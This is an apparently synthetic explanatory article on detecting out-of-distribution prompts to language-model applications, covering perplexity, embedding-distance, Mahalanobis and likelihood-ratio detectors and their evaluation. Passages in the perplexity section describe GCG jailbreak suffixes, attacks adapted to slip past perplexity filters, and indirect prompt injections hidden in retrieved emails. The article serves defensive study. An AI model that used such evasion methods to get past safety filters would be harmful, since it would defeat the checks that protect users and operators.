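# Language models as detectors of out-of-distribution prompts

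## What it means for a prompt to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of judging whether an input belongs to the kind of data that a system's builders planned for. In an application built on a language model, the inputs are prompts, the text that users type or other software passes in. A detector scores how much a new prompt differs from the prompts the builders expected.

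An online kitchenware shop has a support assistant. One customer writes, "The lid of my casserole arrived cracked, can I send it back?" Another asks, "Can you think of a name for a hamster?" A third writes, "My ex-girlfriend ordered a kettle from you last week. Which address did you send it to?"

The casserole prompt is the kind the assistant handles every day. The hamster prompt is harmless but unexpected, because nobody designed or tested the assistant with pet names in mind. The kettle prompt may come from a stalker, but its wording and topic closely resemble the most ordinary question a shop gets, which is where a parcel went. A detector fitted to the shop's usual prompts is therefore unlikely to flag it.

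A prompt is out of distribution, or unexpected, if it does not come from the distribution behind the application's expected prompts. Harmfulness is a separate property and needs a separate check.

The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter called T3 that learns what acceptable prompts look like and treats adversarial prompts, toxic text and off-topic queries all as out of distribution. The paper argues that an attack has to depart from the statistical patterns of normal language to work. This argument is plausible for jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get a model past its safety training) that rely on encoded text or elaborate role-play, but it fails for the kettle prompt, which would work because it is so normal. The filter also learns from about 40,000 general-purpose instructions and conversations,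 and a request for a hamster's name would not be unusual among them.

Unexpected prompts can lead to wrong answers even when they are harmless. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an out-of-scope query for one it supports and gives an unrelated reply. The paper notes that such queries are inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a system can do. Language models specialised for one task can fail more strangely. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked MetaMath, a model specialised for mathematics problems, whether the United States has nuclear power plants. The model turned the question into a calculation with percentages of states and answered 30.

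### From a reference set to an action

Most detectors follow the same steps. The builder collects a reference set of expected prompts, which for the shop might be a few thousand past support questions, and fits a detector on it. For each new prompt *x*, the detector computes an OOD score *S*(*x*), which is higher the less the prompt resembles the reference set. If the score exceeds a threshold λ, the application flags the prompt and handles it differently instead of answering as usual.

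How a system should handle an out-of-distribution prompt depends on the application. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) considers systems that divide work among several specialised agents, with a gate in front of each agent to check whether a request is within that agent's scope. If it isn't, the system can send the request to a different agent or refuse it. For high-stakes actions, the paper suggests combining the gate with policy filters and human review.

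Some papers write the rule with the sign reversed. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) accept a text when its score is at or above λ, so a high score means the text is expected. They choose λ so that a large share of the expected texts, typically 95%, passes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and how bad each error is depends on what happens next. Larson and colleagues care more about missed out-of-scope queries, because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm (an expected prompt that the detector flags) only brings up a fallback message and an invitation to try again. False alarms would be worse for a shop that refuses flagged customers outright.

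### Whose distribution?

In machine learning, "in-distribution" traditionally refers to the distribution of a model's training data. That definition made sense for a small classifier trained on one dataset and used for the same task. It makes much less sense for a large language model, which is first pretrained on an enormous body of general text. That text surely mentions hamsters, and the model behind the shop's assistant could easily suggest a name for one. Shaheen and Mendelson write that training on such broad data blurs the boundary between what is in distribution and what is not.

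The distribution is best defined by the application. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, use "in-distribution" to mean the dataset of the task at hand, not the pretraining data. A prompt is then in distribution if it resembles the ones the application receives when people use it as intended, whether or not the model can answer it. Two applications that run on the same model need separate reference sets, because the same prompt may be unexpected in one and routine in the other.

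A boundary drawn this way is only as clear as the application's purpose. Larson and colleagues designed tasks to elicit out-of-scope queries, but only about 69% of the queries they collected this way were out of scope. Shaheen and Mendelson met the same problem when they fitted a detector on business news and tested it on stories labelled science and technology. The stories it most confidently classified as business news were largely about earnings and markets, including a report of higher profits at Intel. These count as errors under the dataset's labels, though a reader would probably call them business news too.

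### What a language model supplies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that did come gives the probability of the whole text:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · *p*(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_{T−1})

Here *T* is the number of tokens. If the tokens of a three-token prompt receive probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the prompt has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible.

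Pretraining produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower set of texts. After fine-tuning on the shop's support questions, a model assigns a higher probability than before to sentences about cracked lids and late parcels.

A model can also represent a text as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, use embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meaning or style tend to have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can roughly measure how different the texts are. Nearly every detector of unexpected prompts uses these probabilities, embeddings, or other values from inside a model.

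### Near and far

Some out-of-distribution prompts are further from the expected text than others. Zhang and colleagues call text *near-OOD* if it differs from the expected text only in meaning, and *far-OOD* if its domain also differs considerably.

Larson and colleagues' dataset, CLINC150, contains a good near-OOD example. Its supported requests include "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way", while "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope. Both are short, lower-case phone commands that mention "mom", and they differ only in intent (the action that the user wants). An example of far-OOD is the contrast between posts from internet discussion groups and sentences from film reviews, which differ in topic, style and purpose.

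The vocabulary varies between papers. Uppaal and colleagues use *semantic shift* when the meaning moves outside the known classes and *background shift* when the domain or style changes but the classes stay the same. But their semantic-shift tests pair datasets from different domains, so those tests are far-OOD in Zhang and colleagues' terms. Uppaal and colleagues' *same-domain shift* is the near-OOD case.

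Shaheen and Mendelson found that near-OOD inputs were substantially harder for their detector. An application with a narrow purpose should also expect to see these inputs often, since people who write to a shop's assistant, for example, mostly want help with shopping.

### The datasets behind the numbers

Five datasets recur throughout the research:

| Dataset | What it contains | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
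| 20 Newsgroups | About 20,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups | Expected text in far-OOD tests |
| SST-2 | Film-review text, positive or negative in sentiment | Unexpected text, set against 20 Newsgroups |
| CLINC150 | 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries | Near-OOD |
| ROSTD | About 4,590 sentences that annotators wrote to fall outside an existing set of 43,000 requests | Near-OOD |
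| SNIPS | About 15,000 requests covering 7 intents, such as asking for the weather or rating a book | Near-OOD, with some intents held out |

SNIPS contains no unexpected requests, so experimenters make some by removing whole intents from the reference set. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, held out the requests about weather and restaurant bookings. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) objected to this practice as artificial and created ROSTD as an alternative. Their annotators looked at examples of every supported intent and wrote sensible English sentences that matched none of those intents. Different annotators then checked the sentences. About a third of the sentences are underspecified queries, and more than a quarter are subjective questions. Others are requests for actions the system can't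 perform, such as "fix a pot of coffee".

None of the five consists of prompts to a modern chat assistant. Requests in ROSTD and SNIPS average just under seven words, while a prompt to a language model can be several pages long. 20 Newsgroups posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a detector could tell many of them apart by length alone. A near-perfect result on that pair is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work for the kitchenware shop.

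### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution examples the detector catches against the share of in-distribution examples it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes the area as the probability that a random out-of-distribution example scores higher than a random in-distribution one.

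Suppose four expected prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unexpected prompts score 4, 5 and 7. There are twelve ways to pair an unexpected prompt with an expected one. The unexpected prompts that score 4 and 5 are each higher than three of the expected prompts, and the one that scores 7 is higher than all four. The unexpected prompt therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

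AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an application has to use one. FPR95 measures performance at a single strict threshold, set so that the detector classifies 95% of the positive class correctly. It is the false positive rate at that threshold, meaning the share of the negative class that the detector misclassifies. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive.

Uppaal and colleagues treat expected texts as the positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of expected texts pass, and their FPR95 is the share of unexpected texts that also pass, which are misses. Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as the positives. They set the threshold so that the filter catches 95% of harmful prompts, and their FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that it also flags, which are false alarms.

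A single imaginary detector shows how much this matters. Test it on 1,000 expected and 200 unexpected prompts:

| Threshold set so that | Error counted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of the 1,000 expected prompts pass | 60 of the 200 unexpected prompts also pass | 30% |
| The detector catches 190 of the 200 unexpected prompts | It also flags 120 of the 1,000 expected prompts | 12% |

The detector is the same in each row. Published results can cause the same confusion. Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR95 of 2.0% for one version of T3 on OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, meaning it flags 2 in 100 safe prompts. Uppaal and colleagues report 1.2% for one of their detectors, with newsgroup posts as the expected text and IMDB film reviews as the unexpected text, meaning it misses about 1 in 100 reviews. Readers can't use these figures to rank the two detectors because they measure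 opposite errors, and the test data also differ.

Both conventions are old and still in use. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, took the expected class as positive, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Hendrycks and colleagues took the unexpected class as positive, and for text they fixed the rate at 90% instead of 95%. Gangal and colleagues also treat unexpected text as positive, but define the error as the fraction of *flagged* items that are actually expected. Read literally, that is a different quantity. In the second row of the table it would be 120 out of 310, or 39%, and it would change with the mix of prompts in the test. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score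 is reversed.

### The families of detectors

The simplest detectors use an existing model without further training. They compute a prompt's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability, or the distance from its embedding to those of the reference set. Others fine-tune a language model on the reference set and use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the base model gives a prompt divided by the probability the fine-tuned model gives it. Others fine-tune an encoder, which turns text into embeddings, and then measure distance. Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate detector, either on expected prompts only (a one-class detector) or with sample unexpected prompts as negatives, which Hendrycks and colleagues call outlier exposure.

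## Simple scores: perplexity and distance between embeddings

Perplexity and embedding distance are the baseline for trained detectors because they need no training themselves, and there is little reason to train a detector that can't beat them.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

The probability of a whole text is a product of many small numbers, so programs work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

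log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_{T−1})

This sum is the log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a token with probability 0.05 contributes about −3 nats.

The total log-likelihood of a text depends heavily on its length. If every token has a log-likelihood of −3 nats, a 10-token text totals −30 and a 200-token text totals −600, although both are equally predictable per token. A detector that flags low totals would flag the customer who describes a cracked lid in three paragraphs, but it would pass almost any 10-token message, because the tokens would have to average −60 nats each to total −600.

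Perplexity removes this penalty by averaging over the *T* tokens before undoing the logarithm:

PPL(*x*) = exp(−log *p*(*x*) / *T*)

Both texts now have a perplexity of exp(3), or about 20, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Length still matters in smaller ways, because a single rare word makes up much of the average in a very short prompt, while a strange passage can barely change the average in a long one. Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at 8 nats each. The average is 5.5 nats and the perplexity is about 245, which is easy to spot. If the same gibberish follows 980 ordinary tokens, the average is 3.1 nats and the perplexity is about 22, compared with 20 without the gibberish. The usual remedy is to compute perplexity over short windows of text and use the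 highest value. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a finer-grained method that checks for suspicious text one token at a time.

A more basic limitation is that a general-purpose model's perplexity doesn't depend on the reference set. The kitchenware shop can use its past prompts to choose a threshold, but the score only measures how predictable a text is given what the model learned in pretraining. "Can you think of a name for a hamster?" is fluent English, so its perplexity should be about as low as that of many real support questions.

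### When unfamiliar data is more likely

Trying to solve this by training a model on the expected data can fail badly, even though such a model should assign lower likelihoods to other data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

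The likelihoods are in bits per dimension, the image counterpart of the per-token average, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers, which it had never seen, than to the kind of image it was trained on. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.958 on clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

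Two other kinds of model showed the same effect as Glow. One of them, PixelCNN, is autoregressive like a language model, meaning that it predicts each part of an image from the parts before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

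Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The two image sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house-number images, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase.

An example with a single number shows why lower variance can raise likelihood. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Data with that same mean and variance has an average log-density of −1.42 nats. Data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 averages −1.04 nats because it stays closer to the peak of the curve, even though it comes from a different distribution. The gap is 0.375 nats for one number, but an image in these datasets consists of 3,072 numbers. If each contributed the same gap independently, the unfamiliar image's log-likelihood would be 1,152 nats higher.

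The paper's derivation is an approximation, and its calculation for these two datasets covers only a restricted version of Glow. But the experiments matched its prediction that greying an image, which pulls its pixel values towards the middle, raises its likelihood. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the problem as most pronounced when the unfamiliar data is "simpler" than the training data.

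A follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, gives a more general account. The most probable outcomes aren't always the ones that usually occur. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads. But all heads will almost certainly never occur, while totals near 70 are routine because so many sequences produce them. These routine outcomes are called the *typical set*. The paper therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is normal for the training data, not just whether it is high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

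These experiments used images, but text has an equivalent of the constant-colour picture. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts that ended in twenty exclamation marks separated by spaces. Hardly anyone writes like that, but the prompts scored below 18 because each mark after the first few is easy to predict. A threshold that only flags high perplexity lets them through. A builder who uses perplexity should therefore record its normal range on the reference set and treat values below that range as unusual too.

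### Filtering prompts by perplexity

Perplexity became popular as a prompt filter in 2023 in response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack by Zou and colleagues. GCG appends tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them until a model is likely to comply. The resulting suffixes are gibberish, and perplexity is higher for unpredictable text, so it detects them easily.

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 such prompts and computed their perplexity with GPT-2, an older open model. Nearly 90% exceeded 1,000, and all exceeded 200, excluding the exclamation-mark prompts that were only the attack's starting point. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they used for comparison had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from languages other than English.

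Since GCG prompts are long and many of these false alarms are short, the paper's small classifier uses both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. Its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the better of the two fixed perplexity thresholds tested. However, the classifier was trained on attacks, so it is no longer a simple score. It also missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, because they read like normal text and have normal perplexities.

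Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one that checks ten tokens at a time. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. All of those requests pass by design, because the filters are meant to detect gibberish suffixes rather than harmful content.

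On all five models tested, at most 1% of GCG attacks got past the plain filter, and none got past the windowed one. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions across the models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, reaching 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject that many legitimate requests, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

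They also let the attacker adapt by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the attack's objective. With a modest penalty, almost all attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attacks also became less effective, because suffixes that were both fluent and harmful were hard to find. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that escaped the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

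That difficulty protected the filter only as long as attacks relied on this kind of search. Other methods produce readable jailbreaks from the start, for instance by having one language model write prompts for another. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) conclude that perplexity filters work only against GCG-style attacks with unreadable suffixes.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, reports a similar result for attacks that hide instructions in material a model retrieves, such as an email. A filter computed the perplexity of each retrieved email, with a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of benign emails. It caught 68.75% of the emails from Beam Search, an attack that produces random-looking tokens, on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On Pro, it caught none of the emails from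 two attacks that write natural language. Computing perplexity over windows of 20 tokens raised detection of the random-looking attacks to 81% with no false alarms, and to about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

The false-alarm rate is much lower here than in Jain and colleagues' test, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The Gemini team calibrated its threshold on benign emails, whereas Jain and colleagues took theirs from harmful requests and applied it to general instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that one threshold may not suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The kitchenware shop would have this problem with customers who paste in an order number and a tracking link, while the hamster and kettle prompts would pass.

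### Distance between embeddings

An embedding-based score compares a new prompt with the reference set. The builder runs every expected prompt through a frozen model (one whose parameters are not updated) and stores the resulting vectors. The new prompt's score is the distance between its vector and the stored ones.

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* and ignores their lengths:

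cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, it is 0.6 for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). One minus the cosine similarity between a prompt's embedding and the mean embedding of the reference set is a usable out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

A single mean is a poor summary if the expected prompts form several groups. Questions about refunds and questions about oven temperatures may lie far apart, with nothing in between but their average. A *k*-nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to the *k*-th closest reference prompt:

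*S*_kNN(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z* is the prompt's embedding and *z*₍ₖ₎ is that of its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Uppaal and colleagues first rescale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors *u* and *v* is 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*), so the nearest neighbours by distance are also the nearest by cosine similarity. The value of *k* determines how much one odd example matters. If the shop's reference set includes a single request for a hamster's name by mistake, every similar request looks expected when *k* = 1, but when *k* = 10 that happens only if the set contains ten such requests.

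Mahalanobis distance returns to the mean but takes account of how much the reference set varies in each direction. Its square is

*S*_Maha(*x*) = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

where *h* is the prompt's embedding, *μ* is the mean of the reference embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. If the reference prompts have labels, such as intents, the detector computes a mean for each label and uses the smallest distance.

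Suppose the embeddings of expected prompts have two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is only one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, but the second is four standard deviations away because expected prompts vary much less in that direction.

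Uppaal and colleagues tested both scores on a frozen RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that turns a text into 768 numbers. These are three of their dataset pairs, with misses counted at the threshold where 95% of expected texts pass:

| Expected → unexpected text | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Misses, nearest neighbour | Misses, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
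| IMDB film reviews → SST-2 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 21.0% | 0.4% |
| Some news categories → other categories of the same dataset | 0.816 | 0.550 | 84.5% | 93.9% |

The frozen model was nearly perfect at detecting unexpected text from a different domain. It did poorly within one news dataset, where the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance. The paper's analysis of the embeddings suggests this is because pretraining places each domain in its own cluster. A newsgroup post and a film review are therefore far apart, but news stories on different topics share a cluster, and an unexpected topic can lie in the middle of the expected ones. Fine-tuning the encoder can separate such topics, though it has drawbacks.

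A frozen model may well be enough for the kitchenware shop to catch a pasted film review, but it is much less reliable at catching a request about garden furniture written in the same style as other customers' requests.

### Estimating covariance from few examples

The Mahalanobis score needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, and a new application may have too few example prompts to provide one. A matrix estimated from *n* examples has a rank of at most *n* − 1, so it captures variation in at most *n* − 1 independent directions. With sixty prompts embedded by RoBERTa, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 709 of the 768 directions.

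The formula divides by these variances, so it breaks down. Software often substitutes a *pseudoinverse*, which leaves out the zero-variance directions. In the two-coordinate example, suppose all the sampled prompts had a second coordinate of 0. The estimated variances would be 4 and 0, and the pseudoinverse would give the most unusual point, (0, 2), a distance of 0, so it would look normal.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether estimating the covariance matrix from too few examples causes the poor results. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ROSTD with only five examples per intent, then varied the number of examples used for the covariance matrix while keeping the model fixed. AUROC rose from 0.850 with 60 examples to 0.989 with 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400.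 So the embeddings were already good enough, and the covariance estimate was limiting performance. The encoder here was fine-tuned, but the number of examples limits the rank of the covariance matrix in the same way for a frozen one.

The two meanings of FPR95 gave different results in the same experiment. With 60 examples, the detector missed 75.4% of unexpected requests at the threshold that let 95% of expected ones pass. At the threshold that caught 95% of unexpected requests, it flagged 38.0% of expected ones.

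Nobody with a new chatbot has 30,000 examples to spare, so the paper uses *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α *v̄* *I*

Here *v̄* is the average variance over all coordinates, *I* is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The second term adds a little variance in every direction, so no direction has zero variance. If the estimated variances are 4 and 0, their average is 2, and α = 0.1 changes the variances to 3.8 and 0.2. The point (2, 0) then has a squared distance of about 1.05 and the point (0, 2) a squared distance of 20, so the detector again scores the second point as more unusual.

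Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 and repeated each test 20 times with newly drawn examples. In this table of average AUROC, "ROSTD, coarse" is the same dataset with its intents merged into three:

| Dataset | Examples | Plain covariance | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| ROSTD, coarse | 30 | 0.872 | 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 0.853 | 0.907 |
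| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

Shrinkage helps most when examples are scarce. It no longer makes a difference by 1,500 examples, about twice the number of coordinates in an embedding. A model with longer embeddings would need more examples to reach that point.

Two alternatives worked about as well. One keeps the variances and sets all the correlations to zero. The other, the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, calculates α from the data to minimise the expected error in the matrix. On every dataset, the Ledoit–Wolf estimator's AUROC was within about 0.001 of the fixed setting's, so a builder can avoid choosing α by hand with almost no loss.

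The repaired Mahalanobis score is competitive but not clearly the best. The energy score uses the intent classifier's raw outputs instead of distances. With five examples per intent, the Mahalanobis score beat the energy score by at most 0.015 AUROC on ROSTD and SNIPS and was marginally behind on CLINC150. Results on ROSTD and SNIPS varied by about 0.03 or more from one draw of examples to the next, so its lead there means little.

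Shrinkage also doesn't help when an application supports many different kinds of request. As Talur and colleagues increased the number of supported CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope request to the nearest intent's mean fell by 20%. Detection became less accurate because expected requests took up more of the space around an unexpected one.

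## Fine-tuning a model on expected prompts and comparing it with its base

The probabilities from a model fine-tuned on the reference set reflect which prompts are expected in the application, unlike a general-purpose model's perplexity. But these probabilities also depend on unrelated properties, such as a prompt's length and any rare words in it. The likelihood ratio removes much of the effect of these properties by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model assign to the same prompt.

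### Scoring a prompt under both models

The builder takes an open base model and fine-tunes a copy on the reference set with the usual next-token prediction objective. Zhang and colleagues, who have tested the method most widely, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They used nearly the same settings for every dataset, typically training for 10 to 20 passes through the data and keeping the version with the lowest loss on evaluation data. This helps avoid a model that has memorised the reference set and therefore assigns too little probability to new expected prompts.

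Each new prompt then goes through both models, and the score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

*S*(*x*) = log *p*_base(*x*) − log *p*_ft(*x*)

This score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio *p*_base(*x*) / *p*_ft(*x*). It is positive when fine-tuning has made the prompt less probable and negative when more probable. Standard software already computes log-likelihood as the training loss, and Zhang and colleagues say their method can be implemented in three lines of code, but the application must run two models on every prompt.

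Here are three prompts to the kitchenware shop with invented log-likelihoods in nats. Each word, number or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Prompt | Tokens | Base, per token | Fine-tuned, per token | Base, total | Fine-tuned, total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the frying pan I ordered last week?" | 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| "Name my hamster, please" | 5 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −12.5 | −13.5 | +1 |
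| "Order 48213 came without its lid, please help." | 10 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −50 | −35 | −15 |

The fine-tuned likelihood alone ranks the first two prompts in the wrong order. The expected prompt, the frying-pan question, totals −20, and the unexpected one, the hamster request, totals −13.5, so a detector that flags unlikely text would flag the frying-pan question first. The ratio ranks them correctly, with −10 for the frying-pan question and +1 for the hamster request.

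Averaging over tokens would also have ranked those two prompts correctly, because −2.0 is higher than −2.7, but it doesn't help with the missing-lid prompt. That prompt averages −3.5 under the fine-tuned model, well below the hamster request, because the digits of an order number are unpredictable. The base model can't predict them either, so subtracting its score cancels most of the penalty. The remaining difference reflects how much more probable fine-tuning has made the rest of the sentence.

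### Where the ratio comes from

Suppose the builder knew two distributions exactly: *p*_in(*x*), the probability of each prompt among expected ones, and *p*_out(*x*), its probability among unexpected ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, states that the best rule is to flag a prompt when

*p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*) > λ

for some threshold λ. "Best" means that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate, or a lower one, catches a larger share of the unexpected prompts.

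Flagging a prompt *x* adds *p*_in(*x*) to the false alarm rate and *p*_out(*x*) to the share of unexpected prompts caught. The ratio *p*_out(*x*)/*p*_in(*x*) is therefore the detection gained per unit of false alarm, so a builder with a fixed limit on false alarms catches the most unexpected prompts by flagging those with the highest ratios first.

Imagine a shop that only ever receives four different prompts:

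| Prompt | *p*_in | *p*_out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Can you mend a garlic press? | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Write me a poem about soup | 0.05 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| Name my hamster | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

The builder can accept false alarms on 6% of expected prompts. A rule that flags the least likely expected prompts first flags the hamster and the garlic press, which make up 5% of expected prompts. Adding the poem would exceed the limit, so this rule catches only 51% of unexpected prompts. The ratio rule flags the hamster and the poem, which uses the full 6% and catches 89%. The garlic press question is rare among expected prompts but even rarer among unexpected ones, so flagging it catches almost no more of them.

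Nobody knows *p*_out, because unexpected prompts are the ones the builder didn't plan for. Every version of the method therefore has to substitute another distribution, which Zhang and colleagues call an *OOD proxy*. They point out that using likelihood alone is equivalent to using a uniform distribution as the proxy, which makes every string of characters equally probable, including gibberish. Since prompts are mostly written in human language, a model of human language should be a better proxy, and a pretrained base model is the best one available.

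The base model's training data surely includes some questions about parcels and saucepans, which might seem to spoil it as a model of unexpected text. It doesn't affect the ranking. If a fraction ε of what the base model learned is expected text and the rest is unexpected, then

*p*_base / *p*_in = (1 − ε) · *p*_out / *p*_in + ε

and the right-hand side rises whenever *p*_out / *p*_in does. The two ratios put all prompts in the same order.

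A more serious difficulty is that the lemma applies only to the two distributions that go into it. The fine-tuned model approximates *p*_in, based on perhaps a few thousand prompts. And the unexpected messages that reach a kitchenware shop aren't a random sample of everything people write, since many of them are about shopping. Experiments are needed to find out how well the ratio works with these substitutions.

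### Earlier choices of background model

The first versions of this comparison used a much cruder proxy for the base model. *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection on Genomic Sequences*, a documentation page for the software library Alibi Detect, describes a 2019 method by Ren and colleagues that trains one model on the original data and another on a randomly perturbed copy. The perturbations destroy meaningful patterns but preserve general statistics, such as how common each symbol is. These statistics can dominate the first model's likelihood, and dividing it by the second model's likelihood is meant to remove their effect.

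Gangal and colleagues brought the idea from DNA to natural language. Their language models were LSTMs, a kind of network that was common before today's large models. To train the background model, they replaced each word of the expected requests with a random one with probability 0.5. How they drew the replacement words made a considerable difference:

| Score | AUROC, ROSTD | AUROC, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
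| Likelihood alone | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, all replacement words equally likely | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, replacements in proportion to word frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, in proportion to the square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

The SNIPS figures are averages over five random choices of held-out intents. The paper states that ratios always beat the corresponding likelihood, but on ROSTD two of the three ratios have a slightly lower AUROC. The best detector in the paper also used intent labels. It learned the probability of a request given each intent, summed over the intents, and then applied the background correction, which raised its AUROC on ROSTD from 0.974 to 0.982.

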